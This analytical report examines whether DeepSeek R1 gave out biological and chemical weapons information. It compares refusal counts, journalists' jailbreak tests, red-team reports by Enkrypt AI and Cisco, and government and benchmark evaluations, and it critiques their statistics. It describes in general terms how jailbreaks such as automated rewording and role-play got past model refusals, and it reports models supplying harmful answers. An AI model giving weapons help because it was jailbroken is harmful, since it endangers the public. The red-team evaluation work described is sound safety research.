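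In reply to another of her questions, Clark wrote that R1-0528 had responded freely to harmful questions about biological weapons production and that such models "could enhance threat actor workflows". This seems to conflict with his statement that the models posed no materially new risk. Both could be true if he meant that R1-0528 would save an attacker some time without supplying anything unavailable elsewhere. He did not explain what he was comparing R1 with when he called the risks not materially new; it could have been the internet, older open-weight models or American chatbots.

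### How Amodei's claim compares with the figures

The refusal counts are for R1-0528, which DeepSeek did not release until late May, so they can't be the result that Amodei described in February. He was most likely referring to the original R1, for which Anthropic has offered only "most" and "rarely refused". Those phrases are broadly consistent with his remark but weaker than his claim that the model had no blocks at all.

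R1's successor refused four of 24 questions, so refusals were not completely absent. A model that refuses one question in six would answer 24 in a row only about once in 80 tries. If the original R1 refused nothing in a test of similar length and difficulty, it was probably more permissive than its successor. Amodei was exaggerating slightly if R1 did refuse now and then.

There is still no published support for Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's model was the worst of nearly all those Anthropic had tested. Clark's counts compare R1-0528 only with two Claude models, not with any other open-weight model.

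The figures make the contrast with Claude less stark. R1-0528 gave some kind of answer to 20 questions and the Claude models to 11 and 12, so DeepSeek's model answered roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as many. That is a substantial difference in safety training, but smaller than the difference between a model with no safeguards and one that reliably refuses.

Anthropic's evidence on R1's capability mostly counts against the alarming interpretation of the February interview. If R1 supplied accurate, hard-to-find information across the board, it should have scored well on Anthropic's biological tests, and on most of them it did not. It did score well on the hardest weaponization questions, but Anthropic knew this when it concluded that the models created no materially new risk.

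### What Anthropic still has not disclosed

Clark argued in June for keeping such tests private. That would justify withholding the questions, but not withholding how Anthropic decided what counted as a refusal. A model might decline outright, give a vague answer, or answer part of a question and decline the rest. A strict grader and a lenient one could reach quite different totals from the same 24 replies, and Clark did not say whether a person or a program did the grading.

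He also wrote that R1-0528 fell significantly below "the expected 50% refusal threshold for such dangerous content", without explaining who expected it or why. The refusal and biology tests in the Claude 4 system card use no such threshold. One Claude model scored exactly 50% and the other was one question above it, so one or both would have missed a slightly higher threshold. Anthropic may have set the threshold on principle before the test, or it may have based it on its own models' results. In the second case, falling below the threshold would only mean that R1-0528 refused less than Claude.

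Another gap concerns the filters that companies place around a model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's classifiers, programs that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. At the time of that post, five days before Clark's September answers, Anthropic used them only on the Claude Opus 4 family. They appear to be effective, since they blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran the biology prompts from its May safety tests.

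If the classifiers had been active during the 24-question test, Claude Opus 4 should have stopped many more answers than Claude Sonnet 4, which did not have them, but the two counts differ by one. Anthropic therefore probably tested the models without the classifiers or counted only the models' own refusals. Alternatively, the answers Claude gave may have been too harmless to trigger a filter.

Leaving the filters off is a fair way to compare how well each company trained its model, since DeepSeek's own service has filters too. It is less informative about what the public would encounter, because a customer asking Claude Opus 4 these questions in June 2025 would also have faced filters, while someone running a downloaded copy of R1-0528 would not.

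It would be unreasonable to expect congressional testimony to be as detailed as a technical report. Even Anthropic's full report on Claude Opus 4 fell well short of the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed. According to Reed and colleagues, it fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any single test. But Clark cited no fuller report on the R1 tests, so readers can judge his claims about them only from his few paragraphs.

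The simplest and most useful missing figure is a refusal count for the original R1, which Anthropic did not give in March, June or September. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee that December but gave no new test results for R1 (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

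## The Wall Street Journal's test and other tests by journalists

Within days of Amodei's interview, the *Wall Street Journal* published examples of harmful material that R1 would produce. Unlike Anthropic, the newspaper did not sell a rival model, and readers learned at least roughly what R1 had written. But it published only a few examples, not a measurement, and reporters later got similar material from American models.

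### What the Journal got from R1

Schechner began with three things testers had obtained from DeepSeek: instructions for modifying bird flu, a manifesto defending Hitler, and a social media campaign promoting self-harm among teenagers. He reported that R1 was easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Tech Monitor's detailed summary of the article also lists plans for a bioweapon attack and a phishing email with malware. ChatGPT and other Western models refused similar prompts.

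Two of these examples are biological. Tech Edition's *DeepSeek's R1 model was found to be highly vulnerable to jailbreaking* (2025) attributes the attack plans to the Journal's own trial. The source of the bird flu material is less clear, because Schechner credits his opening examples jointly to the Journal and "AI safety experts".

R1 refused some direct requests. When a Journal reporter asked it to describe the Holocaust as a hoax, it rejected the premise as false and harmful, and it directed people asking about suicide to emergency hotlines. According to Tech Monitor, jailbreaks easily bypassed these safeguards. The Journal therefore found that R1's blocks were weak, whereas Amodei had said it had none.

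Schechner also wrote that the apps of major AI developers, including DeepSeek, refuse direct requests for instructions on making weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic reported that R1 answered most of its questions about biological weapons. Both could be right if DeepSeek's app was stricter than the version of R1 that Anthropic tested. However, Schechner was describing the industry in general, and the refusals that Tech Monitor reported concerned the Holocaust and suicide, not weapons.

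The following week, the newspaper's podcast episode *Dangerous Content Can Be Coaxed From DeepSeek* (2025) described the finding more accurately than Schechner's headline had.

### The experts the Journal quoted

Schechner also drew on tests by three security companies, and Tech Monitor gives one example from each. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, got instructions for a Molotov cocktail. CalypsoAI got advice on evading the police, and the Israeli company Kela got malware. These examples support the Journal's general claim that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but none involves a biological weapon or a chemical agent, so they don't corroborate the Journal's biological examples.

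Unit 42's Sam Rubin said that his team had jailbroken R1 "at a much faster rate" than other models. Unit 42 had already published its findings in January. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that basic techniques had been enough for the jailbreaks. Researchers thought American models could also be jailbroken but had become harder to trick, it said.

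Kela had made a broader claim before the Journal's article came out. According to Meyer (2025), in *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, Kela said in a report on 27 January that it had obtained "detailed instructions for creating toxins and explosive devices". "Toxins" could mean anything from a household poison to a recognised weapons agent, and Meyer does not mention whether anyone checked that the instructions would work.

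Kela also noted that OpenAI had patched its recent models against one of the jailbreaks that worked on R1. DeepSeek can fairly be criticised for evidently failing to block a known jailbreak. But a test using a jailbreak that OpenAI has already patched favours OpenAI, and it can't show how the two companies' models would handle a new one.

### DeepSeek's safety pledge

Schechner could not reach DeepSeek for comment. He noted that DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a safety commitment in late 2024 that included a promise to test their models.

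He described the commitment as one made with a government ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, calls it industry self-regulation with implicit government backing. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. The signatories promised to red-team their models for severe threats and to be open about the models' abilities and limits. The commitment also includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which would cover a release like R1.

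International commitments that companies made in Seoul earlier that year put more weight on red lines than the Chinese commitments did. Red lines here means dangers that a model must not pose and steps to take if it does. A company can test a model thoroughly and still release one that a reporter can jailbreak, so the Journal's results don't prove that DeepSeek broke its promise, but they suggest that any testing it did had not led to strong protections.

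### What a reporter's trial can establish

A single success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. The Journal's trial also suggests that the failure was easy to produce, because a journalist got the attack plans, not a specialist in breaking AI systems. Schechner calls DeepSeek an app, and if the Journal used the app rather than the bare model, the plans also got past any filters DeepSeek was running at the time.

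A few successful jailbreaks don't show whether a model fails often or rarely. In DeepSeek's own tests, jailbreaks usually worked on R1 alone but only 4.3% of the time with the company's filters on. Even at the lower rate, a reporter making 20 independent attempts would have about a 58% chance of at least one success.

A reporter without the relevant training also cannot tell whether a biological answer is correct. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a plan with a fatal error can look as professional as a sound one.

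Several details would help readers judge the Journal's biological examples, but neither Schechner's opening account nor Tech Monitor's summary provides them:

- How many attempts the testers made, and how many failed.
- Whether a biologist checked the bird flu instructions or the attack plans.
- How specific the material was. "Instructions to modify bird flu" could describe a paragraph of textbook generalities or a laboratory procedure.
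- Whether any of it went beyond what a search engine would find.
- Which versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the testers used, and whether each model got every prompt.
- Whether the testers wrote the prompts in advance or adjusted them until R1 complied.

The Journal could have answered most of these questions without printing any dangerous material.

### Prompts carried from one model to another

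The last of those details affects the comparison with ChatGPT. If a tester rewords a request until R1 complies and then tries only the final prompt on ChatGPT, ChatGPT will tend to look safer even if it is not, because the prompt was tailored to R1 and ChatGPT was tested only once.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two models are equally weak, and 30% of jailbreak wordings work on each. A reporter tries different wordings on the first model until one works, then uses that wording on the second, which has a 70% chance of refusing. If the reporter does this for four topics, there is about a 24% chance that the second model refuses all four. The reporter would then write that the first model failed every test and the second passed every test.

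The calculation assumes that success on one model is independent of success on the other. In practice, some jailbreaks work on many models, which would make the bias smaller.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in formal tests in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They distinguish direct attacks, which testers build using the system they are attacking, from transfer attacks, which testers build using a different one. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. As an analogy, they say nobody would judge two medical treatments by comparing three-year survival on one with two-year survival on the other. A larger sample would not make such a comparison valid.

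It is unclear whether the Journal worked in this order. It would be fairer to fix the prompts beforehand or to spend equal effort attacking each model. Rubin's remark about speed suggests that Unit 42 attacked several models separately, in which case its comparison would not have this flaw. The US government's later evaluation also found a wide gap between R1's successor and American models, so the Journal was probably right that R1 was weaker, though its examples are poor evidence of how much weaker.

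### NBC News' tests of OpenAI's models

Eight months later, reporters obtained similar material from OpenAI's models. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes how one simple jailbreak produced hundreds of harmful responses from four of them, including instructions relating to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. NBC News withheld the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

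| Model | How people could use it in October 2025 | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Older model, still available in ChatGPT | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT's fallback once users reached a message limit | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free to download | 97.2% (243 of 250) |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 |

Unlike the Journal's examples, these figures are rates. GPT-5's perfect record comes from only 20 attempts, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 16%, by the same Wilson method used for Anthropic's refusal counts. The percentages also cover more than weapons. NBC News's example questions include how to make a poison and how to defraud a bank, so 93% is not the rate at which o4-mini answered questions about bioweapons.

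ChatGPT could switch free users from GPT-5 to the weaker GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours. The jailbreak worked on GPT-5-mini about half the time. OpenAI told NBC News that seeking help with mass harm breaks its rules and that it constantly refines its models to address such risks.

NBC News also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about bioweapons. Individual steps often appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. The accounts of the Journal's test don't mention a similar expert review. Ten answers from one model are a small sample, and R1's answers may not have had the same defect. But Batalis's review shows why a reporter's description of "instructions" doesn't establish that a model gave useful help.

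Experts disagreed about how much such answers matter. Batalis pointed out that published research includes detailed methods, which anyone can find through Google. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, acknowledged that making a weapon remains a major challenge but argued that someone attempting it is still better off with endlessly patient expert help than without it.

When NBC News tried its jailbreak on Claude, Gemini, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok, all of them refused to explain how to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. NBC News does not mention testing DeepSeek. As in the Journal's test, one company's models complied with a prompt that its competitors' models refused, but this time the company was OpenAI. If NBC News found the jailbreak by experimenting on OpenAI's models, the comparison makes the competitors' models look safer than they are, as the Journal's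 may have done for ChatGPT.

### Biological guidance from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

By 2026 newspapers had reported dangerous biological answers from all three American chatbots that Schechner had named as harder to jailbreak. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Gabriel Dance's April 2026 report in the *New York Times*, is based on transcripts that scientists shared. It describes conversations in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, information relevant to biological attacks. Another of the scientists, David Relman of Stanford University, was testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company when it told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's reprint of the report, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

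Scientists like these can judge an answer much better than a reporter. They also know what to ask, so their transcripts may overstate what a novice would get. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that experts found technical inaccuracies in one long answer. The developers replied that many of the tests involved older models and that the examples would not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm.

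In July the Journal reported that since the previous summer, hundreds of ordinary users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and some had received step-by-step guides. OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could follow the guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Experts in biology and counterterrorism who reviewed the exchanges called some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

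This is stronger evidence than the Journal had about R1 in 2025, because it came from real use and specialists had checked the content. It still doesn't give a failure rate, because it includes the number of people who asked but not the number ChatGPT refused. The users' intentions are also unclear, and some may have been testing the system.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in summer 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its safeguards for high-risk models as a precaution. The Decoder reports that OpenAI lowered the risk rating that autumn, and that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. A low refusal rate can therefore be partly deliberate, even at a company that trains its models extensively for safety.

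### The contrast drawn in February 2025

The later reports don't show that Schechner was wrong about the models he compared. NBC News jailbroke four OpenAI models that were all released after his article appeared, and the ChatGPT conversations in the Journal's 2026 investigation also took place later. ChatGPT may well have been much harder to jailbreak than R1 in February 2025.

The reports undermine the impression that DeepSeek differed from American companies in giving a reporter bioweapon material. NBC News' jailbreak worked almost every time on OpenAI's two downloadable models, and nearly as often on o4-mini, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Llama, which is also downloadable, refused the weapons questions, so models with published weights did not always have weak refusals.

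OpenAI suspended the accounts of the users in the Journal's investigation. It did not report them to the authorities, and no US law required it to. DeepSeek could also suspend users of its app, but neither company can cut off someone who is running a downloaded model.

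## Red-team reports by Enkrypt AI and Cisco

The claim that R1 gave out information on chemical weapons comes mainly from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security software for AI systems. It announced its findings on 31 January 2025, five days before Amodei's interview appeared. *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025) said R1 was 3.5 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to produce CBRN content, and had explained in detail how mustard gas reacts with DNA. Cisco published its jailbreak test also on 31 January. Unlike the *Wall Street Journal*, both companies gave percentages, but their figures do not show how often R1 gave useful help with a weapon.

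### The mustard gas answer

Sulfur mustard, or mustard gas, is a chemical weapon that blisters the skin and lungs. The sample DeepSeek-R1 answer in Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) explains how the agent binds to and damages DNA. In its press release, Enkrypt AI called this "a clear biosecurity threat" and warned that such answers could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* repeated the example.

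This reaction is standard toxicology. Doctors study it to understand the injuries, and cancer specialists know it because some early chemotherapy drugs are chemically related to mustard gas and damage the DNA of tumour cells. An attacker has little use for it, since the agent injures people whether or not the attacker understands why. R1's answer doesn't cover any of the steps an attacker would need to carry out, which are obtaining the ingredients, making the agent, storing it and spreading it.

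Enkrypt AI may have had worse answers and held them back, as a responsible company should. If so, the mustard gas answer was a mild sample, and the company should have said so. Readers can't infer from the published answer what any unpublished ones contained.

Two other samples suggest that Enkrypt AI overstated its results. According to the press release, R1 wrote a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations. The answer Enkrypt AI published is an essay on how such groups recruit, with the stated purpose of helping readers counter them. The malware sample is a short program that stays in a computer's memory after it finishes, an ordinary technique on 1980s personal computers. All three answers deal with an alarming subject, but none gives an attacker much help. If Enkrypt AI graded the rest of its test the same way, its success rates partly measure how freely R1 discusses such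 subjects.

### What "3.5 times" measures

Enkrypt AI reported that R1 produced CBRN information in 13% of attacks, and that it was 3.5 times as vulnerable as o1 and Claude 3 Opus and twice as vulnerable as GPT-4o. These ratios imply rates of about 3.7% for o1 and Claude 3 Opus and 6.5% for GPT-4o. R1's rate was therefore about nine percentage points higher than that of o1 and Claude 3 Opus.

A ratio without its underlying rates can describe very different situations, as these invented cases show.

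| Invented case | First model answers | Second model answers | Ratio | Extra answers per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both almost always refuse | 0.35% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Both usually refuse | 14% | 4% | 3.5 | 100 |
| Only the second usually refuses | 87.5% | 25% | 3.5 | 625 |

In the first case, almost no one who asked either model would get an answer. In the last case, a user could get one from either model within a few tries. Enkrypt AI's figures are close to the middle case, but its press release gave the ratio for CBRN content and omitted the 13% figure.

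The "CBRN" label is also misleading. Enkrypt AI described the test as covering graduate-level chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. By that description, it included no radiological or nuclear questions, and an answer about hacking could count as CBRN content. The 13% therefore can't be read as a rate for chemical and biological weapons.

Enkrypt AI did not state in the report's text how many CBRN prompts it used, so the gap between R1 and o1 could be weak or fairly good evidence of a real difference. With 30 prompts, R1's 13% would be about four answers and o1's share about one. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time. With 100 prompts, the counts would be about 13 and 4, and the probability would fall to about 4%.

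Enkrypt AI also did not explain in the text who or what decided whether an answer counted. It described its method in one sentence, which says that it put malicious queries to the model. These were apparently plain requests, since the company described more elaborate attacks only for other tests. Enkrypt AI's 13% success rate and Anthropic's finding that R1 answered most of its biological weapons questions could both be correct. Anthropic was counting refusals, while Enkrypt AI was counting answers with dangerous content, and a harmless answer would add to neither count.

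Enkrypt AI rated R1's CBRN risk "HIGH". It gave the same rating to all five risks it tested, although the success rates of its tests ranged from 6.68% for toxic language to 83% for bias, so the rating adds little information beyond the percentage.

Nine months later, the company's researchers disclosed much more about a similar test in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025). They gave ten commercial models 200 prompts they had written, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 180 prompts from an existing public test. Two people graded every response, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The graders' Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

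On the 200 new prompts, the median model gave unsafe answers to 33.8% of direct requests and 86.0% of requests inside a role-playing jailbreak. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the rate was 27% on direct requests and 84% under the jailbreak. Depending on the attack, the rate ranged from 2% to 28% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and from 89% to 96% for Mistral's small model.

R1's 13% in January can't be fairly compared with these numbers, because the prompts and probably the grading were different. The figure also conveys little on its own. It would look good here, since the median model failed more than twice as often on direct requests. Kumar and colleagues also kept most of their prompts private, so Enkrypt AI could have disclosed the size of its January test and its grading method without publishing anything dangerous.

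### Fifty requests out of fifty

Cisco was more open about its method. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought, worked with the University of Pennsylvania. For each of the 50 HarmBench requests, they ran a program that searched for wording that would get past a model's refusals. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the successful attacks. The assessment cost less than $50.

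ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives most of the results for the six models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the table uses the 36% from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, because ITPro's 26% appears to be a mistake. The last column gives Wilson intervals, calculated as they were for Anthropic's refusal counts.

| Model | Requests with a successful jailbreak | Rate | 95% interval |
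|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 of 50 | 64% | 50% to 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

The jailbreak's success on all 50 requests is compatible with R1 blocking up to about one in fourteen such requests. If the jailbreak works on a share r of all such requests, the chance of 50 successes in 50 is r^50. That chance falls to 2.5%, a conventional cut-off, when r is about 93%.

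R1 complied with only two more requests than Llama. Assuming every model faced the same 50 requests, if two equally vulnerable models differed on two of them, both differences would go in the same direction half the time, so the test can't show which of the two is easier to jailbreak. The seven-request gap between R1 and GPT-4o is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.016), and the gaps between R1 and o1-preview or Claude are far too large to be due to chance.

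Cisco's statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" means that the program found at least one successful wording for each request. R1 may have refused the plain request and many rewordings first. With 20 tries, even a model that refuses 80% of rewordings would almost always comply at least once. Cisco did not report how many wordings the program tried or how R1 responded to the plain requests.

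Cisco's result doesn't support Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's model had no blocks at all, because a model can block every direct request and still fail a test like Cisco's. In 2026, *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek's later V4-Pro blocked all direct harmful requests, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

Some press reports made the test sound stricter or more specific than it was. Cisco had set each model's "temperature" to zero. This setting controls how random a model's choice of words is, not how cautious it is, but ITPro wrote that Cisco had set each model to follow its safety rules as strictly as possible. Dyos reported that R1 had supplied "recipes for chemical concoctions", though Cisco mentioned no recipe in its article. HarmBench puts chemical and biological weapons in the same category as drugs, so an answer about chemicals may not have involved a weapon.

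### The chemical and biological requests

Cisco's table of results by category is more relevant to the weapons claims than the overall score. According to ITPro, the jailbreak worked on R1 for every request in every category. One reader of the table wrote in an online discussion that R1, Llama and GPT-4o did equally badly on chemical and biological safety. If the reader is right, the jailbreak also worked on every chemical and biological request put to Llama and GPT-4o, and those two models blocked only requests on other subjects.

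In that case, Cisco found no difference between R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the subject that caused the most alarm. This would count against the claim that R1 gave out weapons information that American models withheld, at least when a tester used a jailbreak.

However, the category was very small. HarmBench has seven categories, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, so 50 requests spread evenly would give about seven per category. ITPro reported that the jailbreak worked on Claude for 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% of the others. Seven successes out of eight is 87.5%, and Claude's remaining 11 out of 42 is 26%, so the cybercrime category probably had eight requests.

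Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate as low as about 59%, by the same calculation that gave 93% for 50 out of 50. The jailbreak could succeed seven times out of seven on all three models even if its true success rate were 95% on one and 65% on another. The category result therefore can't show that the three models were equally safe, or that R1 was worse.

Cisco did not measure the quality of the answers either. Its researchers counted "affirmative" answers and verified that the jailbreaks had worked, but they did not report asking a chemist or biologist to check the content. Cisco's score is also hard to check against other HarmBench scores, because testers use the benchmark differently. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* notes that one well-known leaderboard gives models the requests directly, while the original evaluation applies 16 kinds of attack to them and uses a different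 grader.

### Whether cheap training weakened R1

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought reasoning (the intermediate steps R1 writes out) and distillation. Capacity Media, reporting on Cisco's findings, attributed the weakness to a smaller training budget. ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked the training methods to the result.

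Cisco's experiment could not provide that evidence, because it compared finished models from different companies. The models differed in size, data, safety training and filters as well as in cost. To test the idea, researchers would have to train copies of one model in different ways and then attack them all with the same jailbreaks.

Cisco's own results also don't fit the suggestion well. OpenAI's o1-preview, another reasoning model, resisted the jailbreak best, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation produced only DeepSeek's smaller models, so it can't explain a weakness in R1.

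R1 and DeepSeek's V3 make a better comparison, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's researchers tested both with 2,232 jailbreak instructions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes a test with jailbreaks that R1 had written, and *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compares later versions of the two models.

| Test | V3, without reasoning | R1, with reasoning |
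|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, without filters | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, updated versions | 66.7% | 39.6% |

R1 was much less safe than V3 in the first test and slightly less safe in the second. In the third, the updated R1 was safer than the updated V3. The first test is also evidence against the idea that a low budget explains R1's weakness, because V3 was cheap too, yet jailbreaks worked on it only slightly more often than on GPT-4o, where they succeeded 30.4% of the time.

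There is better experimental evidence that reasoning training can weaken a model's refusals. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5 models on examples of reasoning made them less safe. At least one of the models received no safety training during that process, which the researchers thought had probably contributed. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), researchers gave R1 models further safety training. The retrained models refused harmful requests that the originals had answered, and the researchers reported no loss of reasoning ability.

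The most likely explanation is that reasoning training erodes refusals unless developers add enough safety training to restore them. DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training, but only briefly. Cisco was probably right that something in R1's training had left it weaker, but its test provided no evidence that the low cost or the use of reasoning was responsible.

### Filters and the people who run the model

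One commenter on Cisco's article objected that R1 was an open-source research model not intended for commercial deployment. Another wrote that filters are a fairly simple way to secure an AI product, and that evaluations like Cisco's could lead to wrong conclusions. A third noted that Nvidia and Amazon were already offering R1, and assumed that Nvidia had found it safe enough, perhaps with extra protection. On this view, whoever offers R1 to customers is responsible for filtering.

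*DeepSeek-R1* makes a similar argument, blaming the missing filters for open models' greater weakness against jailbreaks. It also notes that its test scores for other companies' models include the effects of any filters those companies use. Cisco did not specify whether it tested R1 through DeepSeek's service or as bare weights. If it used bare weights, it was comparing an unprotected model with at least some complete commercial products. The two models with downloadable weights, R1 and Llama, did have the worst scores.

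The reply is that many people who run R1 will not add a filter. Neither Cisco nor its critics said how many, but a filter takes work to build and can block legitimate customers, so some businesses will do without one. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that anyone who downloads the model can alter its safety mechanisms.

The reply is stronger for weapons information than for most other harms. A bank that puts R1 in a customer chatbot has good reason to filter its answers, but a person who runs a private copy to get help with a chemical weapon does not, and nobody else can filter them. The objection is therefore a good defence of using R1 as a component in other companies' products, but not of publishing the weights of a model with weak refusals. At least on Cisco's evidence, the criticism of publishing such weights applies almost equally to Llama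 3.1 405B.

### What the two companies sell

Both companies sell protection against the weaknesses they reported. Enkrypt AI ended its report by recommending safety training, continuous red-teaming, filters and monitoring, and it sells red-teaming and filters. Its press release opened with the fall in share prices after R1's launch. Cisco said its findings reaffirmed the importance of "third-party guardrails", and that its method was similar to the one in its AI Defense product.

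A company that sells AI security products benefits from reporting frightening results and from tying them to a model in the news. This incentive is a good reason to want the counts and grading rules, but it doesn't make the results false. Cisco's test is less open to this concern than Enkrypt AI's because Cisco worked with university researchers, stated its sample size and published poor results for American models alongside R1's. The US government's CAISI, which sells no such products, later found that R1's successor was also much easier to jailbreak than American models.

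The commercial incentive also applies to every model, not just Chinese ones. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and its attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Despite that headline, the range may describe harmful requests in general, as the 100% for R1 did, because Cisco (2026) also lists hate speech and profanity among the content it tested.

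## Later tests by government evaluators, academics and DeepSeek

Later tests support the claim that R1 was unusually easy to jailbreak, on weapons and other subjects, and some of the clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek itself. Results for direct requests are more mixed. In DeepSeek's test, R1 refused slightly more of them than Claude did.

### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the downloadable gpt-oss. According to NIST, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, while the American models responded to 8%. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1, the subject of the February claims, presumably did no better.

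NIST's announcement reports the 94% for all the requests together, with no separate rate for weapons questions, and the examples in TechRepublic's report are phishing and malware. The announcement also gives no rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so the 94% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's refusal counts. The finding that DeepSeek's model was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions comes from a separate test. CAISI set the models to work as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and tested whether an attacker could divert them from the user's task.

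CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without the filters on DeepSeek's service. The weights of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are private, so CAISI must have accessed those models through their developers or a cloud provider, possibly with filters in place. TechRepublic's statement that all the models ran from downloaded weights therefore can't be right.

The results also depend on the choice of jailbreak. TechRepublic put the American models' rates at 5% to 12%. If that range includes gpt-oss, CAISI's jailbreak seldom worked on a model that NBC News jailbroke 97.2% of the time a month later. CAISI's result is good evidence that a widely known attack worked much more often on DeepSeek's models than on their rivals, but it doesn't show that the American models would resist a different attack.

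The Trump administration presented the evaluation as a contest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it compared "American vs. adversary AI" and showed that "American AI dominates". His language goes well beyond the jailbreak result, but it doesn't change the measured percentages. The president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* called the evaluation the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by a government agency, and quoted a Republican congressman who hoped it would help pass a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

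Hartford, who makes models without the usual refusals, asked in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* why CAISI had not tested open models such as Llama and Mistral, and argued that open models generally have fewer layers of protection. Hartford overlooked gpt-oss, an open-weight model that CAISI did test. But one such model gives little basis for comparison, and an earlier academic-style benchmark had included several.

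### Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark

In June 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a test of 26 models. Experienced red-teamers wrote 500 jailbreak prompts for it on threats to national security and public safety. Of these, 180 concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons, including 65 on explosives and at most 67 on chemical or biological weapons.

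For each prompt, the red-teamers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer gave specific, usable help beyond what was easily available elsewhere. Three language models then graded every answer, and the majority decided each question. An answer scored 80 if the majority verdict was yes on four of five questions. A model's risk score is the average over all its answers, so a score of 77 does not mean that 77% of the jailbreaks worked. On the CBRNE prompts, the graders agreed with human judges about 88% of the time.

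Every harmful prompt had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, such as a request for historical information. A model that refuses everything will get an excellent risk score, so the harmless prompts show how often a model also refuses legitimate requests. Knight and colleagues broke down the results by subject for five open-weight models.

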